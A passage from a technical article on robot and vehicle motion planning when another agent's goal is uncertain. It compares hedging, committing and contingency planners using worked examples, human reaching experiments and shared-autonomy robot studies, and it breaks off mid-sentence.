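The best action can also move from the middle to one side as time runs out. *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* analyses a particle that travels at constant speed towards a wall with two narrow slits, at −1 and +1. Noise pushes the particle sideways, with variance ν per unit of time, and a controller steers it at a cost that grows with the square of the effort. Either slit will do, so the uncertainty concerns the particle's own movement and not anyone's goal. With x as the sideways position and T as the time left, the best command is

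u = (1/T) · (tanh(x / (νT)) − x)

For a particle at x = 0.5 with noise level ν = 1, the best command with two units of time left is −0.13, back towards the middle. A controller that ignored the noise would already be heading for +1. With half a unit left, the best command is +0.52, towards +1. The behaviour changes when νT, the noise level times the time left, falls to 1.

This is the same threshold as s = 1 in the reward example. The particle needs no steering at positions where x = tanh(x / (νT)), which is the even-odds condition for u with νT in place of s². Choosing a slit early wastes effort while the noise can still carry the particle to either one.

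*Risk Sensitive Path Integral Control* (2012) found that the controller's aversion to risk doesn't affect when it switches. *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference* (2025), a survey, describes the same behaviour in a robot approaching an obstacle. Far away, the paths to the left and right are about equally probable and the robot favours neither strongly, whereas a deterministic controller picks a side early. In more complex problems, according to *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*, the best command can move back and forth several times between the middle and the sides as the deadline approaches. Some reversals may therefore be correct.

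### Continuous costs and discontinuous actions

The expected cost of a fixed plan u is p · J(u, +1) + (1 − p) · J(u, −1), which is a straight line in p. The hedging planner picks the plan whose line is lowest at the current belief. The lower edge of these lines has no breaks and can only bend downwards, so the lowest expected cost is continuous and concave in p. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* treats this lowest expected cost as a generalised entropy, which measures how uncertain a belief is for a particular decision. For the two goals on the line, the lowest expected cost is 4p(1 − p), which is zero at certainty and highest at even odds.

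Concavity means that, on average, new information can't raise the hedging planner's expected loss, though it can raise the committing planner's. In the version of the pedestrian scene with a wide verge, passing on the left has an expected loss of 100 × (1 − p) and passing on the right 20 × p. At p = 0.49 the committing planner passes on the right, with an expected loss of 9.8. Suppose one more glance is equally likely to move the belief to 0.51 or 0.47. At 0.51 the planner switches to the left, with an expected loss of 49, and at 0.47 it stays on the right, with 9.4. Looking again therefore roughly triples its expected loss, to an average of 29.2. The hedging planner passes on the right in both cases, so its expected loss stays at 9.8.

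The hedging planner's action jumps at the belief where two plans' cost lines cross on the lower edge. Both plans have the same average cost there, so the best cost has a kink but no step. Claude Berge proved a general version of this in 1959. If the cost varies continuously with the plan and the belief, and the planner chooses from a closed and bounded set of plans that doesn't change suddenly, the best cost is continuous. The best plan also varies continuously if there is only one at every belief.

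A strictly convex loss guarantees a single best plan. Under such a loss, a plan halfway between two others always has a lower loss than their average, so if two plans tied for best, the one halfway between them would be better than both. Squared distance has this property, but the Gaussian reward and 0–1 loss don't. Committing is optimal under 0–1 loss, and *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning* (2016) notes that the best decision rule for that loss isn't continuous. The agent must also be allowed to use the halfway plan. This condition fails when a car can pass a pedestrian on either side, because the halfway plan hits the pedestrian.

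Hard constraints can break Berge's conditions in another way. If a planner discards any intent with a probability below 0.01, then when an intent's probability falls from 0.011 to 0.009, the side of the road it had blocked suddenly opens, and even the best achievable cost can jump.

The best choice can jump even when the average cost is smooth. Bonanno and Zeeman (1988), in *Divergence of choices despite similarity of characteristics*, consider people who forecast an uncertain number, with a prize for being nearly right and a fine for being badly wrong. The distribution is skewed, so its most likely value differs from its mean. Someone who cares only about the prize forecasts near the most likely value, and someone who cares only about the fine forecasts near the mean. For someone who cares about both, the average loss can be a smooth curve with two dips, and as the prize gains importance,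 the best forecast then jumps from one dip to the other. These jumps persist under small changes to the model, so a designer shouldn't expect to remove one by adjusting a cost weight slightly. *Mixture catastrophes and Bayes decision theory* (1979) applies the same mathematics, catastrophe theory, to mixtures of symmetric losses, such as the two-goal line.

A planner can even jump to a riskier option as it becomes more pessimistic. In a second example by Bonanno and Zeeman, a worker requests a salary between 0 and 1 and gets the job only if the firm's secret limit is higher. As the worker becomes more pessimistic, the best request falls gradually to 1/6 and then jumps to 1/2. At the switching point, the low request has a one-in-two chance of success and the high one a one-in-six chance, so both are worth 1/12. With slightly more pessimism, the low request is worth less than the high one.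 A car whose cautious option is becoming less reliable could switch to its bold one just as suddenly.

### Jumps that come from the solver

A planner's commands can also jump while the belief hardly changes if its solver finds a local optimum that may not be the global one. With a Gaussian reward of width 0.8, the total reward has two peaks for every p between 0.38 and 0.62. A solver that searches uphill from a starting guess may stop at either peak, and a different guess at the next time step may lead it to the other.

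Starting each search from the previous plan usually keeps the solver on the same side, but it may stay there too long. At a width of 0.8, it would remain near +1 until p fell to 0.38, and at a width of 0.5, until p fell to 0.013, when the other goal is almost certain.

The problem is harder when the planner treats the other agent as a decision-maker. Many such planners look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no agent can lower its own cost by changing only its own plan. *Learning Mixed Strategies in Trajectory Games* (2022) points out that equilibria are hard to compute, so modern methods often settle for local ones, in which each agent's plan only has to be better than similar plans. Peters and colleagues also require only local solutions. A scene can have several local equilibria, such as one where the car goes first and one where the pedestrian does. If each agent computes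 a different one, their plans may be incompatible. Some local equilibria aren't true equilibria, and *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (2025) warns that these can lead to unstable or poorly chosen movements.

A designer can compare successive plans where they overlap to find out whether the belief or the solver is causing reversals. *IntentVLA* uses disagreement in the overlap as a sign of a changed intent. Two five-second plans made 0.2 seconds apart overlap for 4.8 seconds. If they disagree after the belief has moved from 0.52 to 0.48, the planner is probably switching intents. If they disagree while the belief stays at 0.80, the solver is the more likely cause. The designer can check for a solver problem by solving the same step from several starting guesses and comparing the objective values.

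### What reversals do to a moving machine

At a hedging planner's switching point, both actions have the same expected cost, so in theory a single switch does no harm. Repeated switching is harmful because a real machine takes time and energy to change direction.

A robot that starts midway between the two goals and can move 0.2 units per time step could reach either goal in five steps. If a committing planner's command alternates between the goals for ten steps, the robot travels 2 units and ends where it began. A car that reverses a sideways acceleration of 1 metre per second squared in 0.2 seconds produces a jerk (rate of change of acceleration) of 10 metres per second cubed, which passengers feel as a lurch.

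Switching between the pedestrian's two intents also lengthens the stopping distance. A car travelling at 10 metres per second and braking at 6 metres per second squared stops in about 8 metres. If its planner keeps switching and brakes only in every other step, the car needs about 17 metres.

When commands alternate faster than a machine can respond, its path roughly follows their average. On the line, this happens to work well because the robot stays near the middle, where the average cost is about 1, as with the hedging planner. It does waste energy, though. On the road, the average path leads straight towards the pedestrian.

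### Steadying a committing planner

An engineer can reduce reversals without replacing the planner, but the usual methods also delay necessary switches, which can be dangerous. In one simulation by Jain and colleagues, a car with a maximum-likelihood planner acted as if an oncoming driver would go straight. When the driver's left turn became clear, the estimate moved towards the correct goal, but the car was already too far into its manoeuvre to avoid a collision.

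A planner with a switching margin keeps acting on its current intent until the other intent's probability exceeds 0.5 by a set amount. With a margin of 0.05, it switches only when the other intent passes 0.55, so beliefs of 0.52, 0.48 and 0.53 cause no reversals. The planner therefore sometimes acts on the less probable intent. If it is still heading for −1 when p reaches 0.55, its average cost is 2.2, compared with 1.8 for +1 and 0.99 for hedging. The cost of a reversal, c, determines the right margin. Switching from −1 to +1 saves 4p − 4(1 − p), or 8p − 4, which exceeds c when p is above 0.5 + c/8. A margin of 0.05 is therefore right if a reversal costs 0.4.

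A minimum dwell time forbids another switch for a set period after the last one. This limits the number of reversals however much the belief moves, but during that period the planner cannot switch whether its belief in the other intent is 0.51 or 0.99. If the last switch was a mistake, the planner must also wait to correct it.

Smoothing the belief means planning on a running average, for instance 0.8 times the old average plus 0.2 times the latest belief. The three beliefs then become 0.52, 0.512 and 0.516, and the committing planner stays at +1. But the average is not a posterior, and it gives weight to old beliefs even after new evidence has overturned them.

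Smoothing the command applies the same averaging after the planner has chosen. Starting from 0, commands of +1, −1 and +1 become +0.20, −0.04 and +0.17. The machine moves more gently, but the planner has not checked the smoothed command for collisions, and an average of two safe commands may be unsafe. Penalising changes of command inside the cost J is better, because the planner then weighs smoothness and safety together.

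The table compares the delays in two cases for a planner that replans every 0.2 seconds. In one case, the true intent changes and the belief in the new intent jumps from 0.1 to 0.9. In the other, that belief rises by 0.01 per step. Each delay starts when an unmodified committing planner would have switched.

| Repair | Delay after a leap | Delay during a slow rise |
|---|---|---|
| Switching margin of 0.05 | None | 1 second |
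| Dwell time of 1 second | Up to 0.8 seconds | Up to 0.8 seconds |
| Belief smoothing | 0.6 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Command smoothing | 0.6 seconds to change sides, 2 seconds to get 90% of the way to the new goal | The same |

A vehicle moving at 10 metres per second travels 6 metres during a 0.6-second delay. The margin is usually the best of these repairs because it adds delay only when the evidence is weak.

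The belief may cause a longer delay than any of them. If the update treats the intent as fixed, each step to the left cancels one earlier step to the right, so after walking right for three seconds, a pedestrian must walk left for three seconds to bring a belief that began even back to even. Including a probability of switching in the update, as described earlier, shortens the delay. With a 2% chance of a change at each step, and the same predicted steps and σ as before, the belief crosses 0.5 after four steps to the left, or 0.8 seconds. But the belief that a pedestrian walking steadily right intends to go right then settles at about 0.986, so a car that passes only above 0.99 would keep slowing down.

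The switching probability doesn't have to be constant. *Agents and Devices* (2018), which infers which of four goals an agent is pursuing, uses a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t. If the goal never changes, the probabilities of staying multiply to 1/(t + 1), so after 25 steps the model gives the observations at least 1/26 of the probability it would have given them without switching. This reduction is small compared with the benefit of being able to follow a change. But after a minute of updates every 0.2 seconds, the switching probability is only 0.3%, so this rule is less suitable for someone who may turn back late.

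*Assisted Teleoperation in Changing Environments with a Mixture of Virtual Guides* (2020) combines a small switching probability with gradual changes of command. Its system helps a person steer a remote robot by applying forces to their hand, and estimates which plan the person is following. If the person seems to be following none of the existing plans, the system adds new ones with almost no weight and increases their influence as evidence for them accumulates, so the forces do not change suddenly. But if a change in the surroundings makes old plans invalid, the system removes them at once. A car with a switching margin or a dwell time needs a similar exception so that it can immediately drop a plan that has become unsafe.

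## Checking whether one action can serve several goals

In the pedestrian table, hedging is worthwhile only because the car can slow down, which works fairly well for either intent. Such an action must also leave enough time to finish the task once the intent becomes clear, because the car still has to get past the pedestrian after slowing down.

Two lines of research show how much this matters. Neuroscientists have studied people who must start reaching before they know which target is correct, and roboticists have built machines that help a person without being given the person's goal.

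### Distance between goals and time to correct

Suppose a person has to move one hand 20 centimetres to one of two equally likely targets, and can respond to the news of which one it is only after the hand has moved 10 centimetres. They can head for one target and turn if it is the wrong one, or head between the two and then turn. Simple geometry gives the total distance the hand travels:

| Angle between targets | Through the middle | Direct, right guess | Direct, wrong guess |
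|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 21.4 cm | 20 cm | 24.7 cm |
| 90° | 24.7 cm | 20 cm | 32.4 cm |
| 135° | 28.6 cm | 20 cm | 38.0 cm |

At all three angles, the middle path is shorter on average than guessing, though at 135 degrees it saves only 0.4 centimetres. But if a deadline limits the hand to 23 centimetres of travel, the middle path always succeeds at 45 degrees and always fails at 90, while guessing succeeds half the time at both.

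Speed also matters, because people need a certain amount of time to react. If the hand moves 50% faster, it travels 15 centimetres before it can turn. The middle path at 45 degrees is then 23.4 centimetres long, just over the limit, so guessing becomes the better choice.

### People who reach before they know the target

In the reaching experiments, the person is uncertain about which target a computer selects. The target has no plans and doesn't respond to the person's hand. The experiments are therefore evidence about when an in-between movement can succeed, but not about how to read another agent's intent.

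Haith and colleagues varied the angle between targets. In their first experiment, ten people heard four tones half a second apart and had to start moving on the fourth to sweep a cursor through a target 8 centimetres away. In 30% of trials, the target jumped by 45, 90 or 135 degrees between 150 and 550 milliseconds before the last tone. Later jumps left people less time to work out where the target now was.

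After a 45-degree jump, a typical participant aimed at the old target if they started moving within 200 milliseconds, and at the new one if they started after 350 milliseconds. For start times in between, the direction of the reach shifted gradually from the old target to the new one as the start got later. After a 135-degree jump, the direction switched abruptly at a start time of about 350 milliseconds. Six people behaved the same way in a version with only two possible locations, where they always knew where a jump would take the target.

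Targets that are further apart also require less similar arm movements, which might have caused the difference. To rule this out, eight people did the 45-degree task with and without virtual barriers between the targets. People who hit a barrier heard a rasping tone and lost the points for that trial. With the barriers in place, people switched abruptly, much as they had after 135-degree jumps, even though the targets were as close together as before. The barriers had the same effect as a pedestrian standing between a car's two possible paths.

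The researchers explain these results with an optimal-control model that hedges. Noisy evidence gradually changes the model's estimate of the probability that the target has jumped. The model selects the movement that minimizes expected effort plus the penalty for missing each target, weighted by that target's probability. It also accounts for the possibility that the estimate will change during the movement. The model's best starting direction shifts gradually with the estimate for nearby targets and much more abruptly for distant ones.

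However, the model mispredicts the timing of corrections. It treats the two targets alike, so its predicted aim is halfway between them when they are equally likely, whatever the angle. Because its shift in aim is steeper for wide jumps, it predicts that people will finish correcting for a wide jump sooner than for a narrow one. But people took about equally long to correct fully for all three angles, and they started correcting later after wide jumps.

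Haith and colleagues could reproduce this by penalizing misses more heavily when the target had not jumped, but they added that penalty after seeing the data. They also suggest that people may have favoured the original location because the target stayed there in 70% of trials. But in their model, such a prior would delay the halfway point equally at every angle, so it can't explain the misfit by itself.

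In *Motor planning flexibly optimizes performance under uncertainty about task goals*, Wong and Haith (2017) varied reaching speed instead. Sixteen people had to start reaching towards a pair of targets before finding out which one was correct. Slow reaches took about 0.6 seconds and fast ones about 0.33. In a second experiment, ten people had less time to prepare because the targets appeared with the signal to go.

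| Experiment and initial speed | Success of in-between reaches | Success of direct reaches | Share of reaches that were in-between |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 0.20–0.30 m/s | 74.5% | 48.3% | 75.6% |
| First, 0.40–0.50 m/s | 34.9% | 44.7% | 15.7% |
| Second, 0.28–0.30 m/s | 55% | 27% | 57% |
| Second, 0.36–0.38 m/s | 27% | 40% | 31% |

In the first experiment, hedging raised the success rate by 26 percentage points at slow speeds and lowered it by 10 at fast speeds. People usually chose the method that worked better at their speed, though three of the 16 never reached between the targets. Because people chose how to reach, those who are good at turning in mid-reach may have reached between the targets more often, so the success rates might be different if everyone had to use the same method.

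### Averaging costs or averaging plans

An in-between reach isn't proof of hedging. On a rival account, the brain prepares a separate movement for each target and then carries out their average, which in planning terms means averaging plans instead of costs. The two accounts are hard to tell apart in most reaching tasks, because averaging a reach to the left with a reach to the right gives a reach to the middle, which is often also the best single movement.

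The results with barriers and fast reaches count against automatic averaging, since people stopped reaching between the targets when doing so no longer helped. But *Motor planning under uncertainty* (Alhussein and Smith, 2021) points out that these tasks reward going straight to one target. Participants may have picked a target before moving, in which case the results don't show how people plan the in-between reaches they do make.

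Nashed, Diamond and colleagues (2017), in *Grip force when reaching with target uncertainty provides evidence for motor optimization over averaging*, measured how hard people gripped an object as they moved it. A robot pulled the object towards the midline with a force that increased with distance, so moving to a target on either side required a firm grip and moving straight ahead required very little. If people averaged the plans for the two sides, they would grip firmly even while moving straight ahead. Instead, they gripped lightly, much as they did when the only target was in the centre.

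The analysis covers only eight people, and it doesn't rule out that they planned two curved movements, both starting straight ahead, and averaged them. The researchers think this unlikely, because people would then need a different plan for the same target depending on whether it appeared alone.

Alhussein and Smith designed two tests in which the accounts make opposite predictions. In the first, a robot pushed people's hands one way during reaches to the outer targets and the other way during reaches to a central target, and 16 people learned to push back. The researchers then showed both outer targets at once. People would push as they had for the outer targets if they averaged plans, and the opposite way if they made a single plan for the middle. On a scale from −1 for averaging to +1 for a single plan, the forces people applied while reaching, before they saw which target was correct,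 scored +0.77.

The second test used an obstacle in front of one target. An earlier study had found that in-between reaches bent away from such an obstacle and had interpreted this as averaging, but people simply trying to avoid the obstacle would have done the same. Alhussein and Smith therefore used a smaller obstacle, which people went around on the outer side when reaching for the blocked target. Averaging that detour with a direct reach to the other target would bend an in-between reach towards the obstacle. The 26 participants instead veered away from it by an average of 2.7 degrees.

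These tests support the view that people choose a single movement for its expected result, but people differ in how they choose. Wong, Green and Isaacs (2022), in *Motor Plans under Uncertainty Reflect a Trade-Off between Maximizing Reward and Success*, found that people who were more willing to gamble in a separate money test reached between the targets more often. *Deciding While Acting*, a 2023 study, found that a target's probability affected decisions made mid-movement more than the size of its reward did. Human reaching is therefore a better guide to when hedging can work than to how a planner should weigh probabilities against costs.

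An agent may be able to prepare for both goals even if no single movement serves them both. In *Uncertainty Shapes Neural Dynamics in Motor Cortex During Reaching*, monkeys reached for targets in opposite directions. When both targets were equally likely and a monkey started almost at once, about half its reaches went the wrong way. But the brain activity preparing left and right reaches was more similar when uncertainty was highest, and the monkeys could then prepare a new movement faster. A machine can do something comparable by keeping an up-to-date plan for each goal, so it can switch without computing one first.

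### Robots that help before they know the goal

In shared autonomy, a person and an automated system control a machine together. Someone might steer a robot arm with a joystick while the system adds movements. The person's goal is hidden, as a pedestrian's is, but the system, as the ego agent, tries to help the person achieve it.

Many early systems predicted a single goal and then committed to helping with it, often only after waiting for their confidence to pass a threshold. Researchers call this approach predict-then-act.

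Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, proposed a system that starts helping immediately. It uses QMDP, which they also call hindsight optimization, to choose the movement with the lowest expected cost over all the possible goals. It treats only the person's joystick input as evidence about the goal. If it also counted the robot arm's own movement, it would assign more and more probability to whichever goal it was already helping with.

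When the robot's hand is far from every goal, the system's cost is roughly proportional to the remaining distance, so you can picture its help as a sum of arrows, one pointing at each goal, with lengths equal to the goals' probabilities. If the hand is directly between two equally likely goals, the arrows cancel and the system offers no help. If the hand is further back, both arrows point partly forwards. For two equally likely goals, the combined arrow has 92% of its maximum length when the goals are 45 degrees apart as seen from the hand, 71% at 90 degrees, and 38% at 135 degrees.

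This length is a quick measure of how compatible the goals are. It doesn't account for deadlines or obstacles, so a task can score well and still have no usable shared action, as the barrier experiment shows.

In a simple task, ten people with robotics experience used two joysticks to steer a robot arm to a canteen, a block and a cup, once with the expected-cost system and once with a predict-then-act system that began helping only near an object. The expected-cost system was significantly faster and needed less joystick input, but people leaned towards the predict-then-act system. Their average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 for predict-then-act to 7 for expected cost, though with so few people the difference from neutral was not statistically significant. They also felt more in control with predict-then-act, and one participant disliked the feeling that the expected-cost system "has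 a mind of its own".

### A harder task: picking up food

In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) then tested both systems on a task that matters to people who use assistive arms. They recruited 23 people and analysed the results of 22. Participants used a robot arm to position a fork above one of three bites of food. The joystick controlled only two of the arm's six directions of movement at a time, so they had to keep switching modes. Each person tried each of four methods five times: direct control, predict-then-act, expected cost, and a fully automatic robot that picked a bite itself.

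On average, the predict-then-act system helped only 31% of the time and took 29.4 seconds to reach its confidence threshold. With the expected-cost system, people finished the whole task in an average of 18.5 seconds. They also succeeded more often, switched modes less and used the joystick less than with predict-then-act. Eight of the 22 never had to switch modes. This time people preferred the expected-cost system to predict-then-act, although they felt less in control of it.

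The fully automatic robot was the fastest, but it ignored what people wanted. One participant complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". On average, people ranked it below direct control, though the difference was not significant.

The order of the steps probably explains why people's preferences differed between the two tasks. In the feeding task, the hardest part was turning the fork to point downwards. People had to do this first, in the same way for every bite, and the predict-then-act system couldn't tell which bite they wanted until they had already done it. In the grasping task, the arm had to rotate near the end, when the goal was clear and both systems could help.

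The feeding study is strong evidence against waiting to be confident about the goal before helping, but weaker evidence against committing to the most likely goal. A planner that immediately committed to the most probable bite would also have turned the fork downwards and moved it towards the plate. It would have been at a disadvantage only later, when it had to move towards one bite and away from the others. The study didn't include such a planner, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from averaging over goals and how much from helping early.

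### Working around a person

Javdani and colleagues also tested a task more like driving near a pedestrian, because the robot had its own work to do and had to keep out of the person's way. A person tied ribbons around four boxes while a robot stamped them, and they could not work on the same box at once.

Suppose a robot assigns a probability of 0.45 to a person choosing box A, 0.40 to B, 0.10 to C and 0.05 to D. A committing planner assumes the person will choose A and treats the other three boxes as equally free. If B is closest, the robot goes there and has a 40% chance of getting in the way. A hedging planner designed mainly to avoid conflict sends the robot to D, where the chance is 5%. The robot can hedge without slowing down because it can work on D whether the person chooses A or B.

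The study compared three robots. One stamped the boxes in a fixed random order. A predict-then-act robot waited until it was 50% confident, chose a box that didn't conflict with its prediction, and completed the stamp without rechecking the person's goal. The expected-cost robot kept updating its belief and its movement. The researchers recruited 28 people and excluded two from all analyses and another five from the collision analysis because of tracking errors.

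| | Fixed order | Predict-then-act | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time the robot took to finish | 46.4 s | 56.7 s | 64.6 s |
| Time until both had finished | 58.6 s | 60.6 s | 65.9 s |

The expected-cost robot was the slowest, partly because the other two could use a better motion planner. But it never came within 8 centimetres of the person's hand, which the researchers counted as a collision, while the predict-then-act robot spent 0.44% of the time that close. People spent 0.46 seconds waiting for the expected-cost robot, compared with 1.62 seconds for the fixed-order one. Collisions lowered people's ratings, but once the researchers accounted for collisions, the choice of robot had no significant effect on the ratings.

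The safety result doesn't isolate the benefit of hedging either. The predict-then-act robot stopped watching the person once it had chosen a box, so replanning alone might have prevented its collisions, even if it still committed to the most likely intent each time.

### Assistance systems in 2025 and 2026

Newer systems can recognise far more goals, but many still commit to one. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes standard systems as silently helping with the most likely goal, which leaves the person unsure what the robot has inferred. It proposes that the robot move in ways that reveal this, so that the person can correct a wrong guess sooner.

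Whichever planner a robot uses, the person's real goal may not be on its list of possible goals. Hedging can't make up for a missing goal, because a planner averages only over the goals on the list. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a language model that keeps proposing new goals as the scene changes, such as putting food in an oven once the person has opened it. The system then uses Bayes' rule to update the goals' probabilities from the joystick input. If the input fits none of the goals, the robot leaves the person in full control.

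The system keeps a full belief over the possible goals but helps only with the most likely one, and only when its probability exceeds 0.8. Even then, the robot contributes only a tenth of the combined movement command. Committing is reasonable here because the person can easily override the robot, so a wrong guess does little harm.

Twelve people compared it with unaided control and two other systems. One of these was CASPER, a 2025 system that also predicts a single goal but then carries out the whole task itself. CASPER often chose the wrong task, and participants said it "kept interrupting". Eleven of the twelve preferred the new system. Its success rate and total time were similar to those of unaided control, but people spent less time operating the joystick. The study did not compare the new system with one that hedges.

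Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, do use the whole belief. Their system, BRACE, sets a level of assistance between 0, where the person has full control, and 1, where the robot does. When 12 people moved a cursor past obstacles, BRACE's average level of assistance was 0.28 at first and rose to 0.74 as the goal became clearer. People reached the target in 98.3% of trials, compared with 92.5% for the best rival automatic system and 72.1% without help. In a pick-and-place task with three similar bins, BRACE succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 74% and 68% for its two rivals. The rivals also differ from BRACE in other ways, so hedging alone may not explain these gaps.

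The paper includes a theorem on how much a system gains by using the full belief instead of the most probable goal. But its formula compares the belief-based level of help with the best level for the true goal, so it measures the value of knowing the goal (the expected value of perfect information, or EVPI), not the gain from hedging. This value is zero if every goal calls for the same level of help, and otherwise grows with the square of the differences between the best levels.

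Suppose one goal has a probability of 0.6 and needs an assistance level of 0.2, the other has a probability of 0.4 and needs 0.8, and the loss is the squared error in the level. The hedging planner uses the mean level, 0.44, which minimizes the average loss. The theorem's formula gives 0.086, the average loss from not knowing the goal. The committing planner uses 0.2 and has an average loss of 0.144, so hedging reduces the loss by 0.058. Both the loss from not knowing the goal and the reduction from hedging are zero if the goals need the same level, so that part of the conclusion holds.

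According to a second theorem in the paper, the best level of help falls as uncertainty about the goal rises. The proof relies on the assumption that help becomes more valuable as the belief about the goal becomes more certain. This is true of steering towards a particular bin, but turning a fork downwards helps equally with every bite, so the theorem does not conflict with the feeding study, in which early help was the most useful. A designer should therefore reduce help under uncertainty only for the parts of a task that differ between goals.

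### Applying the check to a car

A designer can start by finding the best action for each intent separately. If these actions are the same for the next few seconds, the hedging and committing planners will behave alike, and the simpler one is good enough. If they differ, the designer needs to find a first movement that leaves a workable response to every likely intent, then check that there will be enough time to respond once the intent becomes clear.

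Recorded data can show when an agent's goal usually becomes clear. The goal predictor in BRACE, for example, identified the correct target 74.6% of the time after a quarter of the path, 91.2% after half and 98.7% after three quarters.

Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second must move 2 metres left or right to pass a pedestrian, whose intent will become clear in 1 second. If the car's sideways acceleration can't exceed 2 metres per second squared, the move takes 2 seconds. If the car continues straight ahead without slowing until the intent is clear, it travels 10 metres while waiting and 20 while moving sideways, or 30 metres in total. If it brakes at 6 metres per second squared to half its speed while waiting, it needs only about 17 metres.

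At a distance of 40 metres, the car can keep its speed and wait to see what the pedestrian does. At 25 metres, it no longer has enough room to continue at full speed, but it does if it slows to 5 metres per second, for the same reason that slower reaches made the in-between strategy work. At 15 metres, the car has to brake to a stop, which takes about 8 metres. Within about 8 metres, no action is safe under both intents, and the car has to choose a side or brake to make a possible collision less severe.

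## Building a plan that branches when the intent becomes clear

A car is travelling at 10 metres per second, 40 metres from a pedestrian whose intent will become clear in one second. The car can keep its speed for that second, but a hedging planner that looks for a single fixed plan will make it brake. A five-second plan at constant speed covers 50 metres, which would take the car past the pedestrian. No fixed path past them is safe under both intents, because one side of the road is unsafe if they walk on and the other is unsafe if they turn back. The plan therefore has to end short of them.

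This overcaution is the main complaint against hedging. *LookOut*, by Cui, Casas and colleagues, describes cars that brake early for an unlikely future when they could have kept their speed and still stopped comfortably later. In a crowded scene, a planner may find no acceptable path and leave the robot standing still, which roboticists call the frozen robot problem.

A contingency plan can avoid some of this braking because it has a separate continuation for each intent. The table gives the initial braking for each kind of plan, in metres per second squared. The fixed plan brakes evenly for five seconds. The contingency plan brakes only in the first second, if at all, and then holds its speed for the two seconds the car needs to move aside.

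| Distance to the pedestrian | Fixed plan | Contingency plan |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 0.8 | 0 |
| 30 m | 1.6 | 0 |
| 25 m | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Branching helps most when there is room to wait. At 25 metres, both plans start with the same braking. Once the pedestrian's intent is clear, a car that replans will pass them with either planner.

### Why a single plan is too cautious

A fixed plan uses the same commands whatever the other agent intends, as if the car would learn nothing on the way. Replanning lets the car correct the later commands. But the car carries out the first command before it can replan, and that command already includes the unnecessary braking.

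Hard constraints make this worse, because they apply equally however unlikely an intent is. At 40 metres, the fixed plan brakes at 0.8 metres per second squared whether the chance of the pedestrian turning back is 50% or 0.1%.

Bayes' rule with a Gaussian likelihood never reduces a probability to zero, so a planner with hard constraints needs a cut-off below which it drops an intent. When the probability of turning back falls below the cut-off, the fixed plan goes from braking at 0.8 to not braking, and the next observation may reverse the change. *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* uses this kind of threshold, switching on some of its safety constraints only when the belief in the relevant situation is high enough. A higher cut-off reduces overcaution but leaves the car unprepared for more of what could happen. Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues (2025),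 in *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC*, warn that keeping only the most probable predictions can remove behaviour that matters for safety.

Branching removes this jump at 40 metres, because the car drives straight on for the first second whether or not the planner considers the unlikely intent. The jump remains at 25 metres. There the car has to brake at 2 metres per second squared to keep both sides open, but if the planner drops one intent, the car can start moving aside at once without braking.

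### A two-step example

An agent starts at 0 on a line and has two moves to reach a goal, which is at +1 with probability p and at −1 otherwise. It learns which after the first move. The agent tries to minimize the sum of the squared lengths of its moves, so two short moves are better than one long move over the same distance.

No single unbranched plan can reach both goals, because a fixed pair of moves always ends in the same place. A contingency plan has one first move, x, and two possible second moves, 1 − x and −1 − x. Its average cost is

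x² + p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)(1 + x)² = 2x² − 2(2p − 1)x + 1

which is lowest at x = (2p − 1)/2. The committing planner acts as if the more likely goal were certain and moves halfway towards it. If the guess is right, the second move is also 0.5 and the total cost is 0.5. If it is wrong, the second move is 1.5 and the total is 2.5.

| Probability of +1 | Best first move | Contingency plan | Committing planner | Goal known from the start |
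|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.595 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

When +1 is the more likely goal, the contingency plan saves 2(1 − p)² over committing. This saving falls from 0.5 at even odds to 0.005 at p = 0.95. Knowing the goal from the start would save a further 2p(1 − p), which shrinks more slowly as p rises. At p = 0.8, this further saving is four times the saving from the contingency plan.

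It also matters when the intent becomes clear. Suppose the agent has 25 moves, as in the plans of Peters and colleagues, and the two goals are equally likely. Under the contingency plan, the agent waits at 0 until the intent is clear and then covers the distance in equal moves. Under the committing plan, it sets off towards one of the goals straight away.

| Agent learns the goal after | Contingency plan | Committing planner | Goal known from the start |
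|---|---|---|---|
| 1 move | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.040 |
| 5 moves | 0.050 | 0.060 | 0.040 |
| 10 moves | 0.067 | 0.093 | 0.040 |
| 20 moves | 0.200 | 0.360 | 0.040 |

Neither waiting nor guessing wrong does much harm if the other agent's intent becomes clear early. Both do more harm the later that happens, and a wrong guess becomes much worse than waiting.

In this example, the planner doesn't need to know when the intent will become clear. The best first move is (2p − 1)/25 whatever the branching time, the same as in a plan that heads for the mean goal, 2p − 1. Theil's certainty-equivalence theorem applies because the costs are quadratic and the movement is linear, so an agent that replans could plan for the mean goal without branching.

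A limit on the moves changes this. Suppose the agent has two moves, and neither can be longer than 1. The first move must then be 0, because any other move puts one of the goals out of reach. At p = 0.99, the best first move without the limit would be 0.49 towards +1, for an average cost of 0.52. The limit keeps the first move at 0, for a cost of 1, because of a goal with a probability of 1%. If the planner drops that goal, the first move jumps from 0 to 0.5. So an unlikely intent can still determine a contingency plan, but only through the shared stretch, which has to leave a way to finish under every intent on the list.

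### How a contingency game works

The two-step goal stays where it is, but a pedestrian may slow down or speed up in response to the car. The contingency game of Peters and colleagues combines a branching plan with a prediction of that response. Let u_θ be the car's plan if the intent is θ, and v_θ the pedestrian's movement if the intent is θ. The car chooses all its plans together, to

minimise Σ b(θ) · J(u_θ, v_θ)

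subject to two conditions:

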